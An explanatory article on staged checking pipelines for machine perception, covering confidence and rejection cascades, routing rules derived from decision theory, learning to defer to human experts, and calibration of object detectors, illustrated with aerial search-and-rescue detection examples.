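# Staged checking of machine perception: sending the least reliable outputs to stronger checks

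## What a staged checking pipeline is

A staged checking pipeline is a machine perception system in which a fast model processes every input and a slower, more accurate check processes only some of them. The second check may be a larger model, a closer look at one patch of the image, or a review by a person. Engineers use these pipelines when a learned system produces too many outputs of uneven reliability to examine them all with equal care, as in aerial search, driving and medical imaging.

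In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) ran a detector on one frame of drone video. The camera was pointing straight down from 117 m at a trail of bright gravel, and a walker in red took up a few pixels of the 3,840-pixel-wide image. The first stage, a detector small enough for a drone's onboard computer, marked 16 places as possible people and ranked the walker first. These places were to go as small crops to the second stage, a larger model on the ground.

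*Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2018) defines a detector's task as determining whether an image contains objects of given categories and, if so, returning the location and extent of each. Detectors usually mark each object with a bounding box, a rectangle aligned with the image's edges that fits tightly around the object. Each box has a class label, such as "person", and a confidence score, according to the documentation of Ultralytics, which develops YOLO detectors. The score runs from 0 to 1, but it may not match how often the boxes are correct. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct.

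Suppose a similar frame passes through a full pipeline, with invented scores. The detector draws four boxes, scoring 0.94 for the walker, 0.55 for a boulder, 0.40 for a second hiker half hidden by a bush, and 0.08 for a shadow. The search team has set thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2. The walker's box scores above 0.8, so it becomes an accepted output, which the team uses without further checks. The shadow's box scores below 0.2 and is dropped. The boulder and the half-hidden hiker score between the thresholds, so the routing rule sends both to a larger model, a routing rate of two boxes in four. The larger model processes an enlarged crop of each and returns 0.12 for the boulder and 0.71 for the hiker. Because 0.71 is still below 0.8, the hiker's crop goes to an operator, who decides whether to send a ground party.

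Suppose a third hiker lies under the trees and the detector draws no box there. The routing rule has nothing to send on for this missed object. Such cases are common in aerial search. On photographs from mountain search exercises, Venkat and Anjali found that the complete list of detections from YOLO11n, a standard small detector, covered 81% of the people. The drone sends down only the 16 best crops, which covered 71%, so the ground model received no crop of the other 29%.

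### Hits, errors and average precision

To grade a detector, someone first draws boxes around the real objects by hand. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a hand-drawn box enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 40 by 40 pixels are offset sideways by 10 pixels, they share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so their IoU is 0.6.

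*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), which tests three detectors on aerial search imagery, counts a match at an IoU of 0.5 or more. It matches predictions in order from the highest score down and allows one per person. Venkat and Anjali use a looser rule that requires only the centre of the predicted box to fall inside the marked box, enlarged by 1.5 pixels on each side. The two studies' recall figures are therefore not directly comparable.

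A prediction with a match is a true positive, and one without a match is a false positive. Precision is the share of predictions that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran a detector called Faster R-CNN on 862 images of staged rescue scenes containing 1,097 people. On the clear images, it found about 964 people (a recall of 0.879) and drew 33 false boxes, so its precision was 964 out of 997, or 0.967. With simulated sun glare on water, it found about 690 people (a recall of 0.629) and drew 655 false boxes. Nearly half its boxes were then wrong, which lowered its precision to 0.513.

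Glare leaves visible errors on the screen, but darkness does not. On 300 real night images from a drone, another of the detectors found 2 of 759 people, a recall of 0.003. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call this a silent failure because an operator cannot tell a frame in which the detector missed everyone from a frame with nobody in it. They add that the night images showed city streets, while the detector was trained on rescue scenes, so darkness may not be the only cause of the low recall.

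Both precision and recall depend on the threshold. Raising it removes false positives but also some true positives. Thresholds also transfer poorly to new locations. When Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's thresholds for a fixed rate of false alarms at one location, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times that rate at new locations.

Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance across all score thresholds, which avoids having to choose one. Suppose a set of images contains four people and a detector returns five boxes, which in order of falling score are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box, 2/2 at the second, and 3/4 at the third. The detector misses the fourth person, who contributes zero. The average over the four people is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Some benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve before averaging, which changes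 nothing in this example. A detector raises its AP by finding more objects and by ranking its correct boxes above its wrong ones.

AP figures are reported on different scales. *AegisBench* reports AP at an IoU of 0.5 for the single class "person", and its three detectors reach 0.896 to 0.929 on clear images from the rescue scenes. The figures that vendors quote for COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, are averages over 80 classes and over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A detector that scores 57.5% on COCO is strong.

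### Three designs, and one that is not staged

A rejection cascade narrows an image down in steps. Paul Viola and Michael Jones made it standard in object detection in 2001, and Venkat and Anjali place their own pipeline in that tradition. Because nearly all of an image is background, the first test uses very little computation to check every patch and discard those that are plainly empty. Each later test uses somewhat more computation on the patches that remain, and a patch counts as a detection only if it passes every stage. If each of ten stages keeps 99% of the true objects and 30% of the background patches it receives, about 90% of the objects remain at the end, along with about 6 in every million background patches. Later stages can't recover an object that an earlier one discarded, so designers tune the early stages to let almost all doubtful patches through.

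For example, the drone's onboard detector keeps 16 crops and discards the rest of the frame, and the ground model re-scores those crops. Re-scoring adds no new candidates, but it raised recall on the same crops from 44.9% to 53.7% because the better scores put more real people above the threshold. A paired comparison over 15 locations gave a 95% interval of 2.4 to 12.5 points for the gain. False detections fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per frame, a change that Venkat and Anjali could not distinguish from zero. The evidence comes from one run by a company that funded its own study, and the authors chose the paired analysis after seeing the results.

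A confidence cascade accepts the first model's answer, whatever it is, when that model is confident, and sends uncertain cases to a stronger model. Ultralytics' *Model Routing* gives a version in a few lines of code. The smallest YOLO26 model processes every image. If it finds nothing, or if any of its boxes scores below 0.5, the whole image goes to the largest model, whose boxes replace the first set. But if the small model overlooks one person and its only box is around another, with a score of 0.9, the image is not rechecked and the first person stays undetected.

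Deferral to a person has its own literature, where it is called the reject option. Researchers were studying it by 1970. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe such a system as two parts, a predictor *h* and a rejector *r*. For an input *x*, the system returns the prediction *h*(*x*) if the rejector lets it pass. Otherwise it returns an empty symbol, and a human expert can take over. The word "reject" can confuse readers who also know the literature on rejection cascades, because a cascade rejects a patch when it decides that the patch holds nothing, while a system with a reject option rejects an input when it declines to decide.

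Working systems mix these designs. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a system in which one operator supervises a fleet of search drones, and each detection is scored against a low and a high threshold. When a detection passes only the low threshold, the drone scans further around the spot, and the operator receives an alert that expires if she has no time for it. If the score never reaches the high threshold, the drone drops the detection. If it does, the alert stays open until she responds, because she must approve every suspected target. The system therefore requires human review of high-scoring detections but makes it optional for uncertain ones.

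Like a staged pipeline, an ensemble has several models, but it runs all of them on every input and combines their outputs. It has no routing rule to reduce the work, and Ultralytics notes that it costs more per request.

### Why anyone stages the checks

The first stage is useful only because the stronger check uses a limited resource; otherwise, the stronger check would process everything. For a drone, that resource can be radio bandwidth. The 16 crops total 154 KB per frame, which at two frames a second is about 2.5 megabits a second for one drone and nearly 10 for four. In breast cancer screening with double reading, where two radiologists read the same examination, the limited resource is a radiologist's time.

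In the search for a climber who disappeared on Monviso, an Alpine peak, in September 2024, the stronger check was a return drone flight. ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber* reports that drones took 2,600 photographs of 183 hectares in five hours in July 2025, and that software went through them in one afternoon and picked out a cluster of red pixels. One of the rescuers told the press that they then got up at four in the morning and flew a drone back to see whether the pixels were a helmet. The drone confirmed that they were, and that the dead climber was still wearing it. NDTV reports that people would have needed weeks just to go through the photographs.

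With two models on one computer, the saving is easy to calculate. Ultralytics gives its smallest YOLO26 model an AP of 40.9% on COCO and a time of 38.9 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor (CPU). The largest reaches 57.5% and takes 525.8 milliseconds, more than thirteen times as long. In a confidence cascade every image pays for the small model and the routed share *r* pays for the large one as well:

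mean time = 38.9 + *r* × 525.8 milliseconds

If the pipeline routes 20% of the images, the mean time per image is 38.9 + 0.2 × 525.8, or about 144 milliseconds, a little over a quarter of the mean if the large model processed every image. The right-hand column uses the same calculation with the vendor's times on a graphics processor (GPU).

| Routing rate | Mean time, CPU (ms) | Mean time, GPU (ms) |
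|---|---|---|
| 0% (small model alone) | 38.9 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 65.2 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 144.1 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 301.8 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 564.7 | 13.5 |
| Large model alone, no cascade | 525.8 | 11.8 |

These are a vendor's own measurements, and the times and AP figures come from slightly different set-ups. Ultralytics timed a variant that skips the usual removal of duplicate boxes, and in that variant the two models reach 40.1% and 56.9% AP. This difference hardly affects the calculation. A more important limitation is that the table shows means. A routed image takes 565 milliseconds whatever the average, so the average doesn't show whether a car could brake in time.

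The cascade is also slower than the large model alone when it routes more than about 93% of images on the CPU, or 86% on the GPU. A rule that routes whole images can reach these rates even when most boxes score well. Suppose, for example, that each box has a one-in-ten chance of scoring below 0.5, independently of the others. An image with one box then goes to the large model 10% of the time, and an image with ten boxes 65% of the time. The rule in *Model Routing* also sends on every image without a detection. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) reports that most of the images from its search flights had no people in them. On such flights, a good first stage would find nothing in most frames, and the rule would send all of those to the large model.

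The cascade's accuracy depends on which images it routes, not only on how many. A pipeline that routes 20% of its images may gain much more than 20% of the difference between 40.9% and 57.5% if the small model fails on the routed images and the large one succeeds, but it may gain nothing if the two models fail on the same images.

### Three questions that decide whether it works

How many errors a staged pipeline removes depends on how many it routes to the second check and how many of those the check corrects. Finding out how many remain requires measuring the outputs the pipeline accepted. Suppose a first stage produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and the routing rule sends 200 to the second check. If those 200 include 60 of the 100 errors, and the second check corrects 80% of the errors it receives without spoiling any correct output, it removes 48 errors and leaves 52. More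 than half of the errors remain, even though the second check corrected most of those it received. When the second check adds no errors, the share of errors that remains is 1 − (share of errors routed × share of routed errors corrected), so a low value for either factor limits how much raising the other can help.

Of those 52 errors, 40 are among the 800 accepted outputs, where the pipeline does not detect them in normal operation. Auditing a random sample of 200 accepted outputs would find about ten of them, enough to estimate roughly how many there are. To also catch objects the detector missed, the audit has to sample whole frames, including those in which the detector found nothing.

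## Deciding which outputs to send on

The thresholds so far were simply chosen: 0.5 in Ultralytics' confidence cascade, and 0.2 and 0.8 in the invented search example. Decision theory gives a way to derive such thresholds from the harm errors do and the resources checks use. It also shows that in some pipelines no threshold on the first stage's score selects the right outputs to send on.

### Chow's reject option

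Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (2023) states the model behind the rule, which assigns one penalty to a wrong prediction and another to a withheld one. The system should withhold a prediction whenever the expected penalty for predicting is higher than the penalty for withholding. If the penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for withholding, the system predicts only when its best answer has a probability of at least 1 − *c* of being right.

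For a box that holds either a person or nothing, a withholding cost of 0.2 gives the thresholds used in the search example, 0.2 and 0.8. A team that uses them treats an overlooked hiker and a wasted trip as equally bad, and a second look as one-fifth as bad as either. Few rescuers would agree with that weighting. Suppose instead that an overlooked hiker has a cost of 100, a wasted trip 10 and a second look 1. If *p* is the probability that the box holds a person, dropping it has an expected cost of 100*p* and sending a party has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*). The second look has a lower expected cost than both when *p* is between 0.01 and 0.9, so the team would now check the shadow that scored 0.08, which it dropped before.

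Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of withheld outputs changes with the threshold. Suppose that lowering the required probability from 0.72 to 0.70 cuts the share withheld from 12% to 10%. Each newly accepted output has about a 29% chance of being wrong, so this extra 2% adds about 0.6 percentage points to the error rate. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate without any labelled images, provided the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, as badly calibrated scores do, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

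### The best rule for two stages

Chow's penalty for withholding an output is constant, whatever happens to the input afterwards. In a staged pipeline, the input goes to a second check, which can also be wrong. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, treat Chow's rule as the special case in which the second model never errs, and derive a rule for the general case.

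Call the first stage's answer *h*₁(*x*) and the second check's answer *h*₂(*x*). The routing rule *r*(*x*) equals 1 if input *x* goes to the second check and 0 if the pipeline accepts the first answer. Both models are already trained, so only the routing rule is open to choice. With a limit τ on the routing rate, the problem is to

minimize P(*h*₁(*x*) is wrong and *r*(*x*) = 0) + P(*h*₂(*x*) is wrong and *r*(*x*) = 1)

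subject to P(*r*(*x*) = 1) ≤ τ

Instead of limiting the routing rate, one can set a penalty *c* for each check and minimize the error rate plus *c* times the routing rate. Under mild assumptions, for every limit there is a value of *c* that gives the same solution.

Now let *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₂(*x*) be the probabilities that the first stage and the second check are right about *x*, and start from a pipeline that accepts everything. Routing *x* removes the first stage's chance of error, 1 − *p*₁(*x*), and adds the second check's chance of error, 1 − *p*₂(*x*), plus the price *c*. The net change is *p*₁(*x*) − *p*₂(*x*) + *c*. Routing one input does not alter this sum for any other, so the total is lowest when the pipeline routes exactly the inputs for which the change is negative:

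route *x* when *p*₂(*x*) − *p*₁(*x*) > *c*

The left-hand side is the expected gain from the check. With a fixed budget, the rule amounts to ranking the inputs by expected gain, highest first, and sending them on in that order until the budget runs out, so *c* is the gain at the cut-off. A wrong decision loses the difference between the input's gain and *c*, so mistakes about inputs near the cut-off matter little. The derivation assumes that checks don't affect one another, which is doubtful for a reviewer who tires as the queue grows.

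### When the first stage's score is enough

The usual routing rule takes the first stage's score as an estimate of *p*₁, ignores *p*₂, and routes whenever the score falls below a threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on the true *p*₁ matches the optimal rule at every routing rate if *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₁(*x*) − *p*₂(*x*) put the inputs in the same order. This means that the gain from the check must shrink as the first stage gets better.

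A second check that is equally accurate on every input meets this condition. So does one that halves every error rate, even though it is less accurate on hard inputs than on easy ones. It lowers a 40% first-stage error rate by 20 percentage points and a 10% rate by 5. This partly explains why score thresholds work well in so many pipelines.

The condition fails in the following example, which uses invented numbers. A pipeline handles three equally large groups of images and can send only one of them to the larger model. Group A is so blurred that both models do poorly on it. Group B contains small, sharp objects that only the larger model resolves, and group C is easy.

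| Group | First-stage accuracy | Second-check accuracy | Gain | Overall accuracy if this group is routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blurred) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.757 |
| B (small, sharp) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.833 |
| C (easy) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.753 |

With no second check, overall accuracy is 0.750. The score rule sends group A, which has the lowest scores, to the second check, and accuracy rises to 0.757. The optimal rule sends group B instead and reaches 0.833. Sending a random third of the images would give about 0.781, which is better than the score rule. This can happen even when each group's score equals its true accuracy. If two groups can be checked, both rules send A and B and reach 0.840, so the choice of rule matters most when few checks are available.

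Jitkrittum and colleagues name three situations in which the score rule can go wrong:

- The second model is a specialist. If it classifies dogs very well and everything else badly, a low score on a photograph of a bird is no reason to send it there, because the second model may do worse than the first.
- The labels are noisy. If the labels of some inputs are close to random, neither model can predict them better than chance. The first stage's scores are low on these inputs, and the rule spends its budget on cases that the second model cannot settle either.
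- The data shift between training and use. Scores that were reasonable for the training data may be poor estimates of accuracy in the field, for example when classes that were rare in training become common.

### Learning the gain from examples

The optimal rule depends on the second model's accuracy for each input, but running that model on every input to estimate its accuracy would use up the time that routing is meant to save. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small network, once the two main models are trained, to predict the gain from running the second model using only the first model's output.

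They first run both models on labelled images held back from training. An image's target is 1 if only the second model classifies it correctly, −1 if only the first does, and 0 otherwise. The small network learns to predict this target from all the class probabilities the first model produces, and the pipeline sends the images with the highest predicted targets to the second model. Using all the probabilities lets the network treat an uncertain "terrier" prediction differently from an uncertain "teapot" prediction, even when their top scores are equal. In two variants, the network instead predicts either the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct class, or the second model's top score.

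The dog example comes from their first experiment. The first stage was MobileNet V2, a compact classifier trained on all the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The second was EfficientNet B0, a larger network trained on all the photographs in the 119 dog classes and a varying share of the rest. When that share was 100%, the score rule did about as well as the learned rules. As the share fell, the learned rules did increasingly better than the score rule, especially at low routing rates, because they sent on mainly dog photographs.

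The other two experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of very small images in 100 classes. To test label noise, the researchers gave random labels to the training images of 0, 10 or 25 classes, then trained networks of 8 and 14 layers. With noise, the learned rules were more accurate than the score rule over a wide range of routing rates. To test a shift in class frequency, they cut the training images for some classes from 500 to 50, then tested on equal numbers from every class. The larger network, this time with 56 layers, did better on the rare classes, and the rule trained on the 1, 0 and −1 targets learned to route those classes to it. The paper gives these results as curves, and its networks are small by current standards. The results are better evidence for why the score rule fails than for how much a learned rule would add in a modern detector.

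A learned rule can also overfit. When the researchers trained the dog specialist with 8% of the non-dog images, the gain became harder to predict, and the rule fitted its training images but did badly on new ones. The rule's network had hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units. Informative examples are scarce in this kind of training. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the images, 1,000 labelled images supply only about 100 nonzero targets.

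Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a learned rule's expected loss exceeds the optimal rule's by at most twice the root-mean-square error of its predicted gains. With an error of 0.05, the bound is 0.10, which is more than the 0.083 that the optimal rule gained in the three-group illustration. A team therefore can't rely on this guarantee alone and has to compare the learned rule with the plain score rule on fresh images. The two rules will perform alike if nothing in the first stage's output predicts where the second model errs.

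### Learning to defer to a person

When the second check is a person, she may have information that is not in the image, such as a patient's history. Her errors may also follow a different pattern from a model's. In learning to defer, the developer trains the router on a record of the expert's answers, so that its decisions reflect where that expert makes mistakes.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the classifier and the router together. Their optimal rule is the two-stage rule with a price of zero: defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. To learn it, they give the classifier one more output, "defer", beside its ordinary classes. The outputs are positive and add up to 1. For each training example, the loss is

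−log(output for the correct class) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(output for "defer")

If the expert was wrong, only the first term counts, and training pushes the model towards the correct class. If the expert was right, raising the output for either the correct class or deferral lowers the loss. Suppose that for some image the best class has a probability of 0.7 and the expert is right with a probability of 0.9. At the minimum of the expected loss, the output for that class is 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 and the output for deferral is 0.9/1.9 = 0.47, so the model defers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is "consistent", meaning that the model that minimizes it, among all possible models, makes the optimal decisions.

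Real models can take only certain forms, which is the argument for training both parts together. For example, a simple classifier might be paired with an expert who is perfect on one of two groups of patients. Training the classifier on everyone may produce a compromise that does badly on both groups. It would be better to fit the classifier only to the group on which the expert is weak and leave the other group to her.

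Mozannar and Sontag simulated this situation 200 times with linear classifiers. Joint training beat a pipeline with separately trained estimates of the classifier's and the expert's reliability by 6.4 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 9.1. But the advantage appeared only when they changed the loss so that it did not train the classifier to fit the examples the expert got right.

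Their test closest to real human judgement used CIFAR10H, which records about fifty people's answers for each of 10,000 small images in ten classes. They simulated an average annotator by drawing from those answers, and this annotator was right 95.2% of the time. They used half of the images to learn where the annotator erred and the other half for testing. The jointly trained pipeline reached 96.3%, and the one with separate estimates reached 95.1%, slightly below the annotator alone.

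The comparison is uneven because the experiment did not penalize either pipeline for requesting checks. The jointly trained pipeline sent 48% of the images to the annotator and the other sent only 21%, so extra human work may account for part of the difference in results. The images sent on were also harder for people. The reported figures imply that the annotator was right on about 93% of those from the jointly trained pipeline and 91% of those from the other.

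Another experiment compared joint training with separate estimates at the same routing rate. It used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, and a simulated radiologist who was always right if the image showed a support device, such as a pacemaker, and right 70% of the time otherwise. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a finding ranks above one without it. Across five findings, the best value from joint training was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than the best from separate estimates.

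When the simulated radiologist was equally accurate on every image, estimating her reliability separately did no better than using the classifier's score. This agrees with the ordering condition, which implies that the score rule is optimal when the second check has constant accuracy. Because the radiologist was simulated, the size of the gains depends on error patterns that the researchers invented.

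### Choosing the expert and the information

The theorem about the loss still holds, but a consistent loss can be hard to train with. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) cites recent findings that losses of this type can underfit, meaning the trained model fails to capture patterns it should have learned. In the paper, the router also chooses what extra information the selected expert will receive, before anyone has obtained it. In an aerial search, that information might come from a second pass by the drone. For a given expert, extra information is worth obtaining exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than the penalty for obtaining it.

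Training a router to choose both the expert and the extra source is harder than it looks. Suppose the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 unaided and 0.90 with an extra source, and the second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert, unaided. Montreuil and colleagues show that one natural training loss, which multiplies a term for the choice of expert by a term for the choice of source, can favour the second expert, because the 0.90 option raises the first expert's total even though nobody would use it.

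An alternative method estimates each option's error rate relative to a reference expert whose answers are known for every training record. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and an option errs in 10% of the cases where the reference is right and 60% of the cases where the reference is wrong, the option's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%. With this method, records without the paid information still help estimate how often the reference errs. In tests on retrieval for fact-checking and on the purchase of sensitive data fields, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee when the training records were complete. It has not yet shown the same advantage on images.

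The available experts and their reliability can also change while the system is running, for example when someone goes off shift. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) address this in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. After each decision, their system receives feedback only on whether the action it took was right, so it occasionally acts at random to learn about the alternatives. They prove, for linear models and under some further assumptions, that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. The guaranteed gap shrinks with the cube root of the number of inputs, so halving it takes about eight times as many inputs. Getting the feedback may be a larger obstacle in practice, because the method requires a correctness label for each accepted output, and most pipelines have those labels only for the outputs in an audit sample.

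### Choosing before the detector runs

In a cascade, both models must run on every image that is sent on. *DualRes* (El Hassani and Verelst, 2026) avoids this by routing images before detection. A small network picks the resolution at which the detector will process each image, either 240 by 320 pixels or 480 by 640.

El Hassani and Verelst keep the detector fixed and train only the router, using the detector's loss. High resolution usually gives the lower loss, so a router trained on that loss alone would almost always choose it. They therefore add a penalty that grows as the share of high-resolution images moves away from a target. Ordinary gradient training can't adjust a hard switch between two resolutions, so during training they replace the switch with a randomized, smoother version.

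In ONNX, a standard deployment format, the models averaged 56 milliseconds per image on a CPU when they ran every image at low resolution, 161 when they ran every image at high resolution, and 109 when they ran half at each. A cascade that ran every image at low resolution and then repeated half of them at high resolution would take about 137 milliseconds per image (56 + 0.5 × 161). Unlike a rule based on scores, the router works from the image, so it can also choose high resolution for a frame in which the low-resolution detector would have found nothing.

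El Hassani and Verelst introduce a measure, AUC-Policy, to separate the quality of the routing from that of the detector. For each routing rate, they calculate the accuracy gain as a share of the gain from sending everything to the stronger setting. AUC-Policy is the average of this share over all routing rates. Random routing gets about 0.5. In the three-group illustration, the score rule would get 0.51 and the optimal rule would get 0.79.

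On COCO, DualRes scored 0.700 with the YOLOv6 detector, while four rival methods for which El Hassani and Verelst could compute the measure scored between 0.566 and 0.621. When they attached the trained router, without retraining, to a pair of EfficientDet detectors, a different family of models, the score fell to 0.636. The router therefore kept about two thirds of its advantage over random routing.

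The result also varied with the task. AUC-Policy was 0.894 for number plates and 0.641 for the logos of 352 brands. El Hassani and Verelst attribute the difference to the number of classes, since plates are all rectangles while logos have many shapes and colours. But they also note that logos are often small, and because the three data sets differ in object size as well, they can't isolate the effect of the number of classes. On plates, El Hassani and Verelst report a gain of up to 1.3 points of AP from processing the right images at low resolution. High resolution may therefore have made detection worse on some images, in which case a good router improves accuracy by keeping those images at low resolution.

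### Longer cascades and deadlines

An "I don't know" cascade extends the confidence cascade to a series of classifiers, each with its own threshold. A classifier whose confidence is below its threshold returns "I don't know" and passes the input to the next one, and the last classifier must answer. In *Accuracy-Aware IDK Cascades for Real-Time Object Classification at the Edge*, Ratul, Guo and Yang (2026) built such cascades on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. They set each threshold on validation images so that a classifier's accepted answers reached a chosen precision.

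The table gives their results on 10,000 test images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The four cascades combine different models, and the last row shows the most accurate model running alone.

| Pipeline | Precision set for each stage | Accuracy | Mean time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade 1 | 91% | 83.14% | 17.6 |
| Cascade 2 | 93% | 85.09% | 20.7 |
| Cascade 3 | 96% | 87.96% | 26.8 |
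| Cascade 4 | 98% | 89.35% | 33.1 |
| Swin Transformer alone | none | 89.56% | 45.4 |

Cascade 4 lost 0.2 points of accuracy and saved 27% of the time. Its accuracy is far below the 98% precision set for its stages because the early stages settle the easy images and leave the harder ones for the last stage. The first three classifiers settled 5,806 images and left 4,194 for the Swin Transformer. If those three kept to 98% precision, the Swin Transformer must have been right on only about 77% of the images it received, compared with 90% of all images. Ratul and colleagues add that a middle stage can fall short of its set precision for the same reason. A developer who sets a middle stage's threshold on the full validation set, rather than on the images that will reach that stage, will overestimate its reliability.

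The savings were less consistent on CIFAR-100. One cascade matched the 85.46% accuracy of ConvNeXt, its strongest model, and took 7.95 milliseconds instead of 17.1. Another, with its stages set to 98% precision, took 20.36 milliseconds and reached 85.33%, so it was slower and slightly less accurate than ConvNeXt alone. The paper lists a mean of 2.88 milliseconds for one cascade, although the fastest model available to it takes 2.91 by itself, so small differences between the timings mean little.

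For a moving vehicle, the mean time is the wrong quantity to control. In Cascade 4, 42% of the test images passed through all four models, which takes about 70.5 milliseconds per image based on the models' separate mean times. Running only the Swin Transformer on those images would have taken 45.4 milliseconds each. Hard images also tend to come one after another, because successive video frames show nearly the same scene. If frames arrive every 40 milliseconds and ten in a row need all four models, the pipeline ends up about 300 milliseconds behind.

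Ratul and colleagues state that their cascades do not enforce a deadline for individual images, and they suggest buffering or thresholds that adapt to the load. Earlier work by Abdelzaher and colleagues, which they cite, minimizes the expected time subject to a deadline. A deadline changes which checks are worth including, since a correct answer that arrives too late is useless. With 50 milliseconds per image, Cascade 4 could not finish all its stages. Going straight from AlexNet, Cascade 4's fastest model, to the Swin Transformer would take about 47 milliseconds on average for an image that is sent on. That leaves less than 3 milliseconds for variation, and the Swin Transformer's running time varies more than that of the lighter models.

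## Whether low scores find the errors

The score-based rules described so far work only if wrong outputs tend to have low scores. This depends on how the scores rank the outputs, which is separate from calibration. Missed objects are a further problem because they have no score.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration compares scores with frequencies, while ranking concerns only the order of the scores and is good when errors score below correct outputs. A detector can have either property without the other. Suppose two detectors each draw ten boxes, eight right and two wrong, with these invented scores:

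| | Eight correct boxes | Two wrong boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.80 each | 0.80 each |
| Detector B | 0.40 each | 0.30 each |

Detector A is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of its boxes with a score of 0.80 are right, but its scores don't show which two are wrong. If the pipeline can run only two checks, it has to pick two of A's boxes at random and will catch 0.4 errors on average. Detector B is badly calibrated, since all its boxes with a score of 0.40 are right, but checking its two lowest-scoring boxes catches both errors.

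A routing rule with a fixed budget therefore needs only the ranking. Calibration matters when the threshold is a fixed number, as in Chow's rule. A threshold of 0.5 would route none of A's boxes and all of B's.

Recalibration brings scores closer to observed frequencies but barely changes their order. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) applied isotonic regression to Deformable DETR, a trained detector. This method uses labelled images to fit a curve that never falls, then replaces each score with the frequency the curve gives for it. The detector's calibration error on COCO fell from 12.8% to 1.3%, while its AP, which depends on the order of the scores, stayed at 44.1%. A pipeline that sends the lowest-scoring fifth of boxes to a stronger check would select nearly the same boxes before and after recalibration.

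Even scores with both properties leave errors among the accepted outputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, a perfectly calibrated detector could have scored the 200 routed outputs 0.70 and the 800 accepted ones 0.95. One in twenty of the accepted outputs would then be wrong, and since all 800 have the same score, the scores can't be used to tell which ones.

### Measuring calibration for boxes

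The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). The evaluator sorts the boxes into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and precision in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of boxes. If one bin has 60 boxes with an average score of 0.90 and a precision of 0.80, and the other has 40 boxes with an average score of 0.50 and a precision of 0.55, the D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 8%.

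Precision depends on how well a box must fit to count as correct. At the common threshold of 0.5 IoU, a box that barely passes counts the same as a perfect one. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) therefore proposed a localisation-aware error, LaECE, which compares the confidence score with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If 80% of the boxes in a bin are correct and their average IoU is 0.75, the score should be 0.60.

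Kuzucu and colleagues go further and drop the 0.5 limit, so the ideal score is the IoU itself. In one of their examples, a box around a car has an IoU of 0.48. Its ideal score is 0 under LaECE, as if there were no car, and 0.48 under their version. The second score is more useful for routing, because a box that half fits a real car is worth checking again. But this score is no longer a probability of being right, so a team can't use it with a threshold derived from Chow's rule.

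D-ECE also depends on which boxes are included. Researchers commonly compute it only on boxes that score above 0.3, which leaves out many of the doubtful boxes that a routing rule has to sort. Of the five detectors Kuzucu and colleagues compared, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE with a cut-off of 0.3 and the best with a cut-off of 0.7.

For very small objects, the IoU limit can count a box as wrong when it is only a few pixels off. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in thermal images from drones, where the smallest boxes measure about 4 by 12 pixels. Shifting such a box by two pixels sideways and one down cuts its IoU to 0.30, so it counts as wrong. The same shift leaves a 32 by 96 box with an IoU of about 0.87. When they trained a detector with an extra loss that pulls scores towards correctness as defined by IoU, its calibration got worse. In the images with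 the lowest contrast, its calibration error (LaECE) rose from 6.9% to 7.6%. A detector trained this way gives low scores to people it has found, and a routing rule then sends them to the stronger checks.

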